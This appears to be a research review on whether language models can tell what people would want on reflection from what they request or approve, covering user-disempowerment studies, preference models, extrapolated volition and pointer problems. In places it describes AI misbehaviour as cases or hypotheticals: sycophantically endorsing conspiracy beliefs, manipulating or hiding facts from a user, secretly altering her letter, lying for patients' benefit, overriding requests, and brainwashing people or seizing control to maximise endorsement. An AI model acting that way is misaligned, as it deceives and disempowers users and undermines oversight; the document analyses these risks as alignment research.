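To see whether people liked these conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations. The middle column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the last covers those with signs that it had happened.

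| What may be distorted | How it could happen to Ruth | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | the assistant confirms that her manager is plotting against her | above average | above average |
| Value judgements | it declares him toxic and says she is right to leave | above average | below average |
| Actions | it writes the whole letter, and she sends it word for word | above average | below average |

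The middle column is what one would expect if people approve of help they would reject on reflection, but there are other explanations. People who ask for a verdict or a script may still be pleased with it a year later, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The data therefore can't show how often what people approve of differs from what they would want on reflection.

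### Regret and its absence

Some users later regretted what they had done with Claude's help. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many then told Claude that the message didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

These cases mix two kinds of regret. Someone who regrets a message as soon as it is sent, before any reply, is reconsidering the message itself. If the regret comes after the other person has blocked them, they may be reacting to the outcome, and might have been happy with the same message if it had worked. Only the first kind of regret is direct evidence of what the person would have wanted after a calm pause.

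The low approval in the last column of the table is also less informative than it looks. Sharma and colleagues identified distorted actions and value judgements partly by expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising.

The opposite pattern appeared in another group of about 50 cases, which involved distorted beliefs. People had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories or similar ideas that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Their approval depends on the false belief, so it is weak evidence of what they would want with accurate information. A developer who trained a model to minimise expressed regret would reward it for endorsing false beliefs that people never discover are false.

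The study's estimate that 0.018% of conversations led to actions against people's values is probably too low. A person who regrets a message may never go back to tell the assistant, and the study looked at each conversation separately.

### What a preference model rewards

According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often supplement ratings with training data generated from documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Under these documents, models should look beyond the literal request to people's interests and goals. Human feedback still plays a central role.

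Guidance of this kind could lead a model to do more than win immediate approval, but a developer's aim is not evidence that the model represents what a particular user would want on reflection. A model could appear to follow the guidance by advising every angry person, including Colin, to wait until morning, without representing what Colin in particular would want.

Sharma and colleagues tested one part of this training, using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. They began with 3,600 invented conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers took $N$ of these at a time and kept the one the preference model scored highest, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for high scores, so the share of disempowering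 replies should rise with $N$ if the preference model tends to score them above other replies, and fall if it tends to score them below.

The share of disempowering replies neither rose nor fell substantially. Two other selectors, one built always to choose disempowering replies and one built always to avoid them, showed how far the share could have moved. The result complicates the simple story that training rewards whatever people like at the time. Raw thumbs-up ratings suggest that people prefer disempowering conversations, but the preference model neither strongly favored such replies nor reliably discouraged them.

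In one example close to Ruth's case, a user has drafted a text asking a roommate to pay the bills on time, but worries it will make things awkward and asks whether to send it. One reply says the message is good and tells the user to send it. The other also leans towards speaking up, but ends by asking what the user is afraid the roommate will say. The preference model scored the first 1.026 and the second 0.626. If the formula above applies to these scores, they predict that people would choose the first reply about 60% of the time.

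We don't know which reply the user would have endorsed a week later. The model that labelled the replies also sometimes gave different labels to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "you know best". So even a preference model that consistently avoided "disempowering" replies might have learned only to favour phrases like that.

### What people say and what they choose

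Instead of using ratings, developers could ask people what they want from an assistant, or watch what they do. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that the two methods can give different results. They created 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each compared 15 pairs and chose the email in each pair that they would rather have an AI help with.

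When participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first on average. But urgency was almost uncorrelated with how strongly they had preferred help in each scenario, while effort had a correlation of 0.597. A rule that weighted the factors by participants' own rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices. Weighting all four equally predicted 58.9%, and weights derived from the choices predicted 61.3%.

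Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. The average ranks for urgency and effort were 2.06 and 2.18, so participants ranked them as almost equally important. The choices were hypothetical, and the most accurate rule had an advantage because its weights came from choices in the same study. Participants also wanted help with urgent routine emails more than with urgent unfamiliar ones, so urgency might have had opposing effects that cancelled out, although this interaction was not statistically significant. Even so, people's explanations were a poor guide to their choices. In the final survey, 66% mentioned urgency and only 32% mentioned effort.

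Lai and colleagues conclude that systems should learn from behaviour instead of surveys. Behaviour may better predict when people will accept help, but it doesn't show what they would want on reflection. Suppose Ruth says she wants help with urgent emails but in practice hands over the difficult ones, including a letter to a bereaved colleague. If somebody pointed this out, she might decide that effort is a good reason to use an assistant. Or she might decide to write the difficult letters herself because they matter most to the people who receive them. Neither her survey answer nor her past choices show which she would choose. Similarly, some of the users who sent Claude's messages word for word regretted it, even though their behaviour had revealed a preference for doing so.

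*From Weights to Words* (2026) reports an experiment in which 450 people made choices about moral dilemmas and 449 made choices about films. In one version, a model used these choices to infer what seemed to have mattered to each person and stated it in plain language, and the person could affirm or remove each inference. This lets people reject a mistaken description, but agreeing with a description is not the same as endorsing the preference it describes. Ruth could affirm that she hands over the difficult emails and still wish that she didn't.

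Recommendation systems raise the same problem. A video site can recommend what people tend to click on, or it can ask about their *ideal preferences*, meaning what they wish they preferred, and recommend videos to match. The second approach would help someone who watches quarrels every night but would like to watch more history. However, it relies on what the person currently wishes they preferred, and they may not realize how dull they would find the history. The site could learn more by asking again after a few weeks of the new recommendations, but by then the recommendations might have changed the person's taste.

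### Letting people reflect before they judge

A training signal could also come from people who have thought before judging. Blair and colleagues used their reflective dialogues to build a reward model for each participant, which is a language model that reads the person's dialogue and then judges new cases on the person's behalf. To decide what else to ask about, it looks for the case it is least sure of, using

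$$\text{uncertainty} = 1 - |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}|.$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.55 that the person would call a character's behaviour respectful and 0.45 that they would not, its uncertainty is 0.9. For a case with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, its uncertainty is only 0.1, so the model queries the person about the first case.

In the study of respectful behaviour, these reward models averaged 68% accuracy, adjusted for the unequal numbers of yes and no labels, compared with 59% without the reflective exchange. In the study of self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. The size of the improvement in the second study is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 percentage points.

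Reflective dialogue did not always predict people's judgements best. A small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person did worse than the dialogue in the first study, at 59%, but better in the second, at 79%. But the network needed several times as many examples, and the dialogues ran on GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old.

The improvement may come more from clearer explanations than from changed minds. Only 7 of the 21 participants in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second went through the extra round intended for people whose views had changed. Blair and colleagues report that the method helped even when opinions were fixed, and suggest that reflection helps people communicate what they think. But several people in the first study said in interviews that their idea of respect had developed during the conversation, sometimes because of the model's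 suggestions. The dialogues averaged about 16 to 18 minutes, and the researchers did not ask anyone again on a later day, so it is unclear whether those new views lasted.

### Looking for later endorsement directly

Two searches of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that predicts from a conversation what a person would endorse on reflection, or that looks for a representation of this in a model's hidden states. The searches did not use terms specific to probing, so they may have missed such a study.

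The closest work is *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collects the kind of data a direct test would need. It introduces BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant when it ends. BITE then watches for a related event and asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT for affordable places to visit, compares booking sites and books a trip. The confirmation email triggers the second question. Alice now knows more than she did during the conversation but hasn't yet travelled, so her answer is closer to a considered judgement than to a verdict on how the holiday went.

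Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which had a follow-up. Trust changed most clearly, and mostly went down ($p = 0.045$). Participants attributed the changes to activities such as checking other sources and looking at the options again, not just to the passage of time.

This is suggestive, but the sample is tiny. BITE collects six ratings, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one reaching $p < 0.05$ by luck would be about 26%. The follow-ups also cover only conversations that the software matched to a later event. And 71 examples are too few for a convincing probe. One of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe could almost certainly fit 71 labels perfectly even if they were random, and too few examples would be left to test it properly.

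A changed rating also gives a researcher only part of the information they need. Kanwal and Tran point out that measuring reflective endorsement requires deciding how to elicit it and which parts of what happened to treat as open to revision. If Alice lowers her rating, she may wish that ChatGPT had suggested other cities or told her to check the prices, or that she had planned the trip without it. The result also depends on when someone asks her. Alice might think well of the advice when she books, badly of it when it rains, and well of it again a year later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore treat neither rating as the correct one.

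Another approach collects both judgements at once. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice, once by what that person would most want to receive right then and once by what would most help in the longer run. Researchers could use such rankings to test whether a model encodes immediate appeal separately from longer-term help. But the second ranking is a stranger's forecast of what will help, which is closer to a judgement of what the person needs than of what they would want on reflection. It would also be the same for Ruth and Colin unless the participants knew something that distinguished the two.

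## Whether a learned model of people can supply the target for extrapolated volition

Some alignment researchers think that if a model already accurately represents what people would want on reflection, developers might be able to make that representation the goal of a far more powerful system, instead of trying to write the goal themselves. Whether this could work depends partly on whether models distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they request or approve of. Even if models do, the plan could still fail in several other ways.

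### Fred and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004) introduces extrapolated volition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, and describes in four ways what would be wrong with giving him box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would later wish he had chosen box B (hindsight endorsement). His final goal was to get the box with the diamond. And he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was, so box B is his reflective want under an idealisation that adds a single fact.

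Box B is the better choice under all four descriptions, so Fred's helper doesn't have to decide which of them matters. Ruth's helper might have to, because what she endorses in hindsight can differ from what she would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that takes information about a person's mind, such as a readout of the brain, and computes what an improved version of that person would want. He says little about how the computation would work, but he proposes three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. It would be high if Ruth's view of resigning depended on which friend rang first. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Ruth would probably accept the case for waiting until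 morning once someone explained it, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, she would find the result incomprehensible.

The full proposal covers everyone. The AI would serve "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would shut down or call a programmer.

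Extrapolated volition therefore goes well beyond what Ruth would want after a night's sleep, which is one person's short-distance volition. A model that accurately encoded such wants for everybody would supply some of what the proposal requires, but not a way to combine different people's wants or a prediction of what they would want after many years of learning.

### Pointing at something already learned

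In 2004, Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to write the extrapolation procedure as an ordinary program, and assumed that people would teach it to a generally intelligent AI. Language models might offer a shortcut, because they have already learned a great deal about people. Developers would then need only a *pointer*, a procedure that picks out the right item in a model's representation of the world so that a system can use it as a goal.

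John Wentworth's forum post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. It treats a person as an agent who has a model of the world and acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where $X$ stands for the things in the model that the person cares about. The person infers most of these things and cannot observe them directly. Ruth, for example, wants her colleagues to respect her, and would not be satisfied if they only pretended to. An AI that serves her should therefore aim at $u(X)$ itself and not at her estimate of it. But $X$ belongs to her model of the world, which may be wrong. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving them what they want. An AI that adopts a person's model also adopts its mistakes, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that matches $X$.

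Wentworth accepts that some concepts carry over between different pictures of the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, so even an alien with a very different picture of the world could recognise it. It is an open question whether "what Ruth would want on reflection" carries over as the concept of a tree does, or fails to, like the concept of a ghost.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align an AI that learns in the way the brain does, has described a deliberately simple way to use a pointer. His AI would have a world model and a separate component that assigns a positive or negative value to each thought. Developers would let it learn the concept of human flourishing from human language. They would then find the internal activity that represents the concept, perhaps by checking what is active when a character in a video says "human flourishing", and give that activity a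 very high value. Byrnes compares the result to a person who becomes devoted to the moon because someone they idolise loves it, and who would be horrified by a plan to blow it up. He doesn't claim to know that his plan would lead to a good future, but he says he has no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

Byrnes chose flourishing over extrapolated volition because he can recognise examples of people flourishing but would have no idea whether a given future matched humanity's extrapolated volition. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he doesn't know how to give such an AI a goal with a complicated description, such as what an idealised version of us would want. The goals he thinks he could install are simple or concrete concepts, or ones tied to an immediate check or to people's feelings.

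Developers could also point an AI at a process instead of a concept. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a 2023 forum post, suggests pointing the AI at human values or, if the model has no clear concept of those, at "the process of moral philosophy" by which people try to work out what they value. The AI would then help complete the process and act on its output. In Ruth's case, pointing at values means finding a stored answer to what she would want in the morning, while pointing at the process means getting the model to simulate her sleeping on it and thinking it over, and using the result. Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to pointing at a process, which requires a model that can compute what a person would want on reflection but doesn't have to encode the answer already.

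### The argument

The case for using a learned model of people in this way has five premises.

1. A capable predictor of what people write models their desires.
2. It distinguishes what they would want on reflection from what they ask for and approve of.
3. Developers can locate this item in the model and build a pointer to it.
4. The pointer still picks out the right thing when a system optimises for it and keeps learning.
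5. What it picks out has authority over what people ask for.

If all five premises are true, a learned model of people can supply at least the individual wants from which extrapolated volition starts. But someone could find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%.

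### Whether predictors model desires

There is fairly good evidence that language models represent people's immediate aims. Kwon's probes could decode what the sender of a message wanted, and Cheng and colleagues changed models' replies by steering along directions associated with assumptions about what the user was seeking. Andreas explains why learning to predict text might produce such representations.

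*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* cites a theorem that a system must retain all the information from its training data that affects which action is best if it is to act optimally, but can discard the rest. An AI that drives a car needs information about heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility, but not about planes overhead. Similarly, a language model needs information about a person's desires when they affect what the person writes next, but it probably doesn't need information about what Ruth would want in the morning while it is predicting her midnight message.

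Real models are not optimal, and the theorem doesn't specify how they would store the information. So the premise is plausible, but mainly for desires that already affect the text.

### Separating wants from mistakes

To distinguish a reflective want from a request, a model has to treat some of what people do as a mistake. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle which parts are mistakes. They describe a person's behaviour $\pi$ as the result of a reward function $R$, which says what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into actions, whether well or badly:

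$$\pi = p(R).$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Suppose Ruth always writes angry letters at midnight and civil ones in the morning. The table gives four explanations.

| What Ruth values | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|
| Civil letters | well when calm, badly when angry |
| Angry letters | well at midnight, too timidly in the morning |
| Angry letters at midnight, civil ones in the morning | always well |
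| Civil letters at midnight, angry ones in the morning | always does the opposite of what she values |

Every row predicts the same behaviour, so watching Ruth for longer would not show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some implausible explanations are about as simple as any. The third row, for example, needs only a description of what Ruth does and the assumption that she always does what she values. An observer needs a further assumption to prefer the first row, such as that anger leads people to make mistakes.

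One reply is that language models learn from text in which people say which of their own actions were mistakes. Someone who writes "I was furious and didn't mean it" is explaining their earlier behaviour. The explanation is also behaviour, so an observer who favoured the second row could attribute it to morning timidity. But most people would accept the explanation, and a model trained to predict what people write would tend to learn the same interpretation.

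Another reply is that the definition of a reflective want already states the idealisation, such as a night's sleep and a certain set of facts, so the model mainly has to predict what Ruth would sincerely say under those conditions. A researcher can check the prediction against what she says in the morning. The difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified then applies to the choice of idealisation, because nothing in Ruth's behaviour shows whether calm improves her judgement or merely makes her timid. Their result shows that people have to decide what counts as an improvement, but it doesn't show that models can't distinguish reflective wants from requests.

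Researchers can learn more about what people value if they also know what people believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, begin with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded it when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a researcher knows that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval shows that they value grasping. More generally, Lang and Forré write a person's rating of an observation $o$ as

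$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega,$$

where $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the person believes a feature $\omega$ is present and $R_\omega$ is how much they like it. A researcher who knows the ratings and the beliefs can try to solve for $R_\omega$, and then use it to judge what actually happened.

The solution isn't always unique. Suppose Ruth rates a plan 5 if she believes it will both get her out of her job and preserve her reference, and 0 if she believes it will do neither. She might value leaving at 5 and the reference at 0, or leaving at 2 and the reference at 3. Her rating of a plan that she believes will achieve only one of them would determine both values. Lang and Forré prove that the solution is unique if a person's beliefs cover enough combinations of features.

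Their basic method requires the researcher to know what the person believes and which features they care about, although they suggest that a language model could help supply this information. The method corrects for false beliefs but not for moods, so even if it worked perfectly on Ruth's midnight ratings, it would reveal only what she values while angry.

People also care about much more than they can show by their actions, and a single message shows very little of it. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that an AI must therefore predict most of a person's values from a limited sample.

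### Finding the right item

Even if a model represents what people would want on reflection, developers still need a way to locate that representation, and a method trained on examples may pick out something else that fits the examples equally well. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in a 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to report information it has but people can't check.

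In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through cameras. Developers train a *reporter* to read the AI's internal state and report whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. The reporter could learn to translate the AI's own information about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Both methods give correct answers to every training question, because the people were right in those cases. But if a thief fools the cameras, a reporter using the second method will report that the diamond is safe.

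A pointer to reflective wants could fail in the same way. If the training labels are what people say the next morning, a pointer to "what the person would say" fits every label. This becomes a problem when the assistant can influence what the person says. It could hide the news about Ruth's manager, or spend the evening praising her letter, and so get her to say in the morning that she still wants to send it. An assistant that aimed at what she would say would then have succeeded, even though she had not reflected under the right conditions.

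The gap is narrower for Ruth than for the diamond, because what Ruth would want on reflection is closely tied to what she would sincerely say under suitable conditions, while the diamond's location doesn't depend on what anybody says. The pointer therefore has to capture those conditions, including that nobody has hidden relevant facts from her or manipulated her. Developers could include training cases in which people were misled and later found out, but this would not cover deceptions that nobody ever discovers. Christiano and colleagues considered several general remedies, such as penalising complicated reporters, and described how each might fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their report doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce the wrong pointer.

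Researchers might avoid the problem by reading the model's concepts directly. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that an advanced AI would store its concepts in a consistent format because many parts of the system would have to use them. The post also mentions evidence against this in existing models. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower accordingly but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. If a model stores even a simple fact in several unconnected ways, it may have no single representation of what Ruth would want.

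Byrnes discusses a different error, in which the activity that developers find represents a person saying "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself. The risk seems greater for extrapolated volition, because text that uses the phrase is mostly argument about Yudkowsky's idea, so a pointer found through the phrase might pick out philosophical essays. Building the pointer from matched pairs like Ruth and Colin would avoid this error but would still leave the problem of what people would say.

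### Optimisation and further learning

A pointer can be right about almost every plan and still fail when a system searches for the highest-scoring one. Suppose most plans have real values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the pointer scores them perfectly. One plan in 1,000 triggers a flaw in the pointer, so it scores 10 when its real value is −10. The system considers a number of random plans and carries out the one with the highest score.

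| Plans considered | Chance that at least one exploits the flaw | Average real value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −5.96 |

A little searching improves the result, but a lot makes it much worse than choosing at random, even though the pointer is right about 99.9% of plans throughout. High accuracy on ordinary test cases, which probing studies usually measure, is therefore weak evidence that a pointer would be a safe goal for a powerful system. The numbers here are invented, but Liang and colleagues' simulated shop showed a similar pattern, where training on immediate feedback made customers more satisfied while they got less of what they needed.

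*The Pointers Problem* gives a more extreme example. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but they can't object to killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that they prefer worlds in which mass killings stay out of the news.

If the pointer is to what a person would want on reflection, the system might also exploit it by changing the person. Byrnes warns in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI whose only goal was for people to be pleased with its answer in the long term might try to take over the world and brainwash them. People's endorsement in hindsight would therefore be a dangerous goal.

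Further learning creates a separate problem. Byrnes expects that as his AI learns more, the things it associates with human flourishing may stop occurring together, for instance if people could turn themselves into something that no longer seemed human. The developers would not control which of those things it kept valuing. The same could happen with a model's concept of what a person would want on reflection. A model might begin with a single rough idea of what Ruth would want once she had thought about it. If it later became able to predict what she would want after one night, after ten years and after reading any book, it would have many answers, and the original pointer might not determine which to use.

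Using the pointer less aggressively would reduce the problem with optimisation. If the system in the example above instead picked at random from all plans that score more than 0.5, about 0.2% of its choices would exploit the flaw, and the average real value would be 0.73 no matter how many plans it considered. Yudkowsky also adds some caution to his proposal by giving predictions of regret more influence than positive instructions, especially at long distances. So the premise is much more plausible for an assistant that uses the pointer to catch likely mistakes than for a powerful system that maximises the pointer's score.

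### Whether understanding values was ever the hard part

Matthew Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about how much progress language models represent. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett asks whether Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should now consider alignment easier than they once did, since GPT-4 seems to follow directions and respect moral constraints fairly well. He argues that developers can now obtain a function that judges outcomes roughly as people would, and that Yudkowsky used to treat this as an important unsolved problem. He does not claim that the three expected AIs to fail to understand human values, and he accepts that getting an AI to care about such a function is a separate problem.

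Yudkowsky replied that he had always been writing about what an AI prefers, and that putting something into its preferences is different from putting it into its predictions. His 2004 text partly supports him. It assumes an AI intelligent enough to extrapolate volition, and treats choosing a good goal as easier than designing a framework that doesn't lead the AI to wipe out humanity. But it also warns that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One problem in that example is the developers' crude training signal, and a language model could now give them a much better one. Barnett is right that this is progress, even if it was not the hardest part of the problem.

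Barnett's evidence supports the premise that predictors model what people want, and shows that developers can extract some of this information just by asking the model. It is less relevant to whether models distinguish reflective wants from requests. GPT-4 could answer moral questions well using information about what people generally approve of, without representing anything that distinguishes Ruth from Colin. Yudkowsky's reply mainly concerns whether a system would adopt the right goal and keep it under strong optimisation.

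### Authority over the request

Even knowing exactly what someone would want doesn't settle what to do about it. In Yudkowsky's example, a helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes for him, hand over box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him learn from his mistake. Similarly, Ruth's assistant could mention the reference, offer to keep the draft until morning, write a civil letter instead, or write the angry one and tone it down without telling her.

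The main argument for giving authority to what a person would want on reflection is that the want is their own. When an assistant reminds Ruth about the reference, it appeals to something she would care about if she were calmer. But this gives the assistant a reason to raise the issue, which is much weaker than a right to decide it for her.

Yudkowsky thinks a friend should not extrapolate someone's volition beyond what that person would readily agree with, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, another person should accept his decision. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. But if Fred makes a fatal wish to a powerful genie and orders it to stop warning him, Yudkowsky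 doesn't think granting the wish would help Fred.

An assistant that usually predicts reflective wants correctly can still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it overrides a request. In the earlier example of 1,000 conversations, the request conflicts with the reflective want in 200. Suppose the assistant's predictions are 90% accurate in both the 200 and the other 800, and it overrides the request whenever it predicts a conflict. It would correctly override 180 requests and wrongly override 80, so about 31% of the people it overrules would still want what they asked for on reflection. If it asked a question instead, those 80 people would lose only a little time.

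Overriding people can also lead to deceiving them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system trained to produce good outcomes might learn to lie for people's benefit, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works because confident patients are more likely to keep taking it. They therefore want honesty to be a constraint that no benefit can outweigh, which would rule out secretly toning down Ruth's letter. An intervention can override a request without intent to deceive, as Kwon's steering did when it suppressed criticism people had asked for.

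What Ruth would want on reflection can therefore justify telling her a fact, asking her a question or suggesting a delay. It rarely justifies doing something other than what she asked, except perhaps when the harm would be severe and irreversible. Ruth can also give the assistant more authority in advance. If she asks it on a calm afternoon never to send messages for her after midnight, refusing to send the letter that night respects her earlier decision.

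Humanity as a whole can't give permission so easily. Yudkowsky's requirement for wide agreement is a partial substitute, but people today couldn't check whether their extrapolated selves agreed. The objections to ideal advisors are also more serious when extrapolation goes as far as his proposal allows, because the advisors may have little in common with the people they advise.

### Whether the distinction is the crux

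It might seem that the whole argument depends on whether models encode reflective wants. Its importance becomes clearer if one considers three possible findings.

Models might already encode what a person would want on reflection by the time the person finishes a message. Developers could then try to use that representation as the target, and experiments with matched pairs could help them find it. Such a representation would strongly support the premise that models distinguish reflective wants from requests, but the problems of optimisation and authority would remain. It would probably also cover only what people want after brief reflection, since people write a great deal about what they regretted the next day, but nobody has written anything after a thousand years of thought.

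Alternatively, models might compute reflective wants only when they simulate reflection, much as Prakash and colleagues' models worked out characters' beliefs only when a question required it. Developers would then have no stored answer to use as the target, but they could use the process instead. They could also state the idealisation explicitly and run the simulation many times to measure the spread of results. If the simulated Ruth wanted to resign in 55 of 100 runs, the system should leave that decision open. Her rejecting the insults in 97 runs would be a much firmer result.

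Simulation would become less reliable as the reflection got longer. If each simulated day had a 99% chance of matching how the real person would think, the chance that a whole year would match would be under 3%. In practice, errors might partly cancel out, and some wants would stay the same despite them. But a model that simulates one night well could still be a poor guide to extrapolated volition.

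The remaining possibility is that models do neither, and predict reflective wants no better than a general rule about what people regret. In that case, the learned model could not supply the target as it stands. Developers could train it on data about what people endorse later, or have real people reflect and let the AI act on their conclusions. Both would be slower than using an existing model, but supporters' reasons for wanting extrapolated volition would not change.

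Encoding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the argument to succeed, though a model must be able to tell reflective wants from requests, either by storing the answer or by computing it. A successful matched-pair experiment should change the minds of people who doubt the argument because they think models know only general norms, but it gives little reason for a change of mind to people who think no learned pointer would survive strong optimisation.

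### Aiming at something else

Some researchers reject extrapolated volition as a target. Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that much work on alignment assumes rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They doubt this and treat lasting disagreement as normal. They want AI systems to behave *appropriately*, which means following the norms of a particular setting, and they want different communities to be able to set and revise their own rules.

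An assistant could follow such norms without predicting what Ruth would want in the morning. A good secretary handed a furious letter at midnight might ask whether it could wait, because that is part of doing the job well. Norms are also easier to observe than reflective wants, so people can object to them and change them. But norms treat Ruth and Colin alike unless something in the conversation distinguishes them. The norms themselves may also be bad, as in a workplace where everyone accepts that managers bully their staff.

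Leibo and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky less than it first appears, because he proposes that an AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and leave options open where their future decisions are unpredictable. But if Leibo and colleagues are right about how much people would still disagree after reflection, an AI following extrapolated volition would have little to act on.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no one's preferences can override. Under it, an AI should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to different people's values only within those limits. They object that extrapolated volition defines success entirely by what people would want, so developers would have to solve the whole extrapolation problem to know whether they had succeeded. Developers can already test accuracy and competence by comparing a system's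 claims with the facts and its advice with the results. An AI would also need both to work out what people would want if they knew more. The standard would forbid a well-meant lie even if idealised people would approve of it.

These are good reasons to adopt such a standard whatever else an AI aims at, but the standard doesn't settle what to do about Ruth's letter, which could be lawful, truthful and well written. Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal, and treat a choice between contested goals as a legitimate matter of values. That leaves open whether the assistant should serve the goal Ruth has at midnight or the one she would have in the morning. They also defend their standard partly on the grounds that people aspire to it when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to deal with. This is also a claim about what people want on reflection, but it is easier to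 check than a claim about Ruth, since researchers could give people time and information and then ask them.
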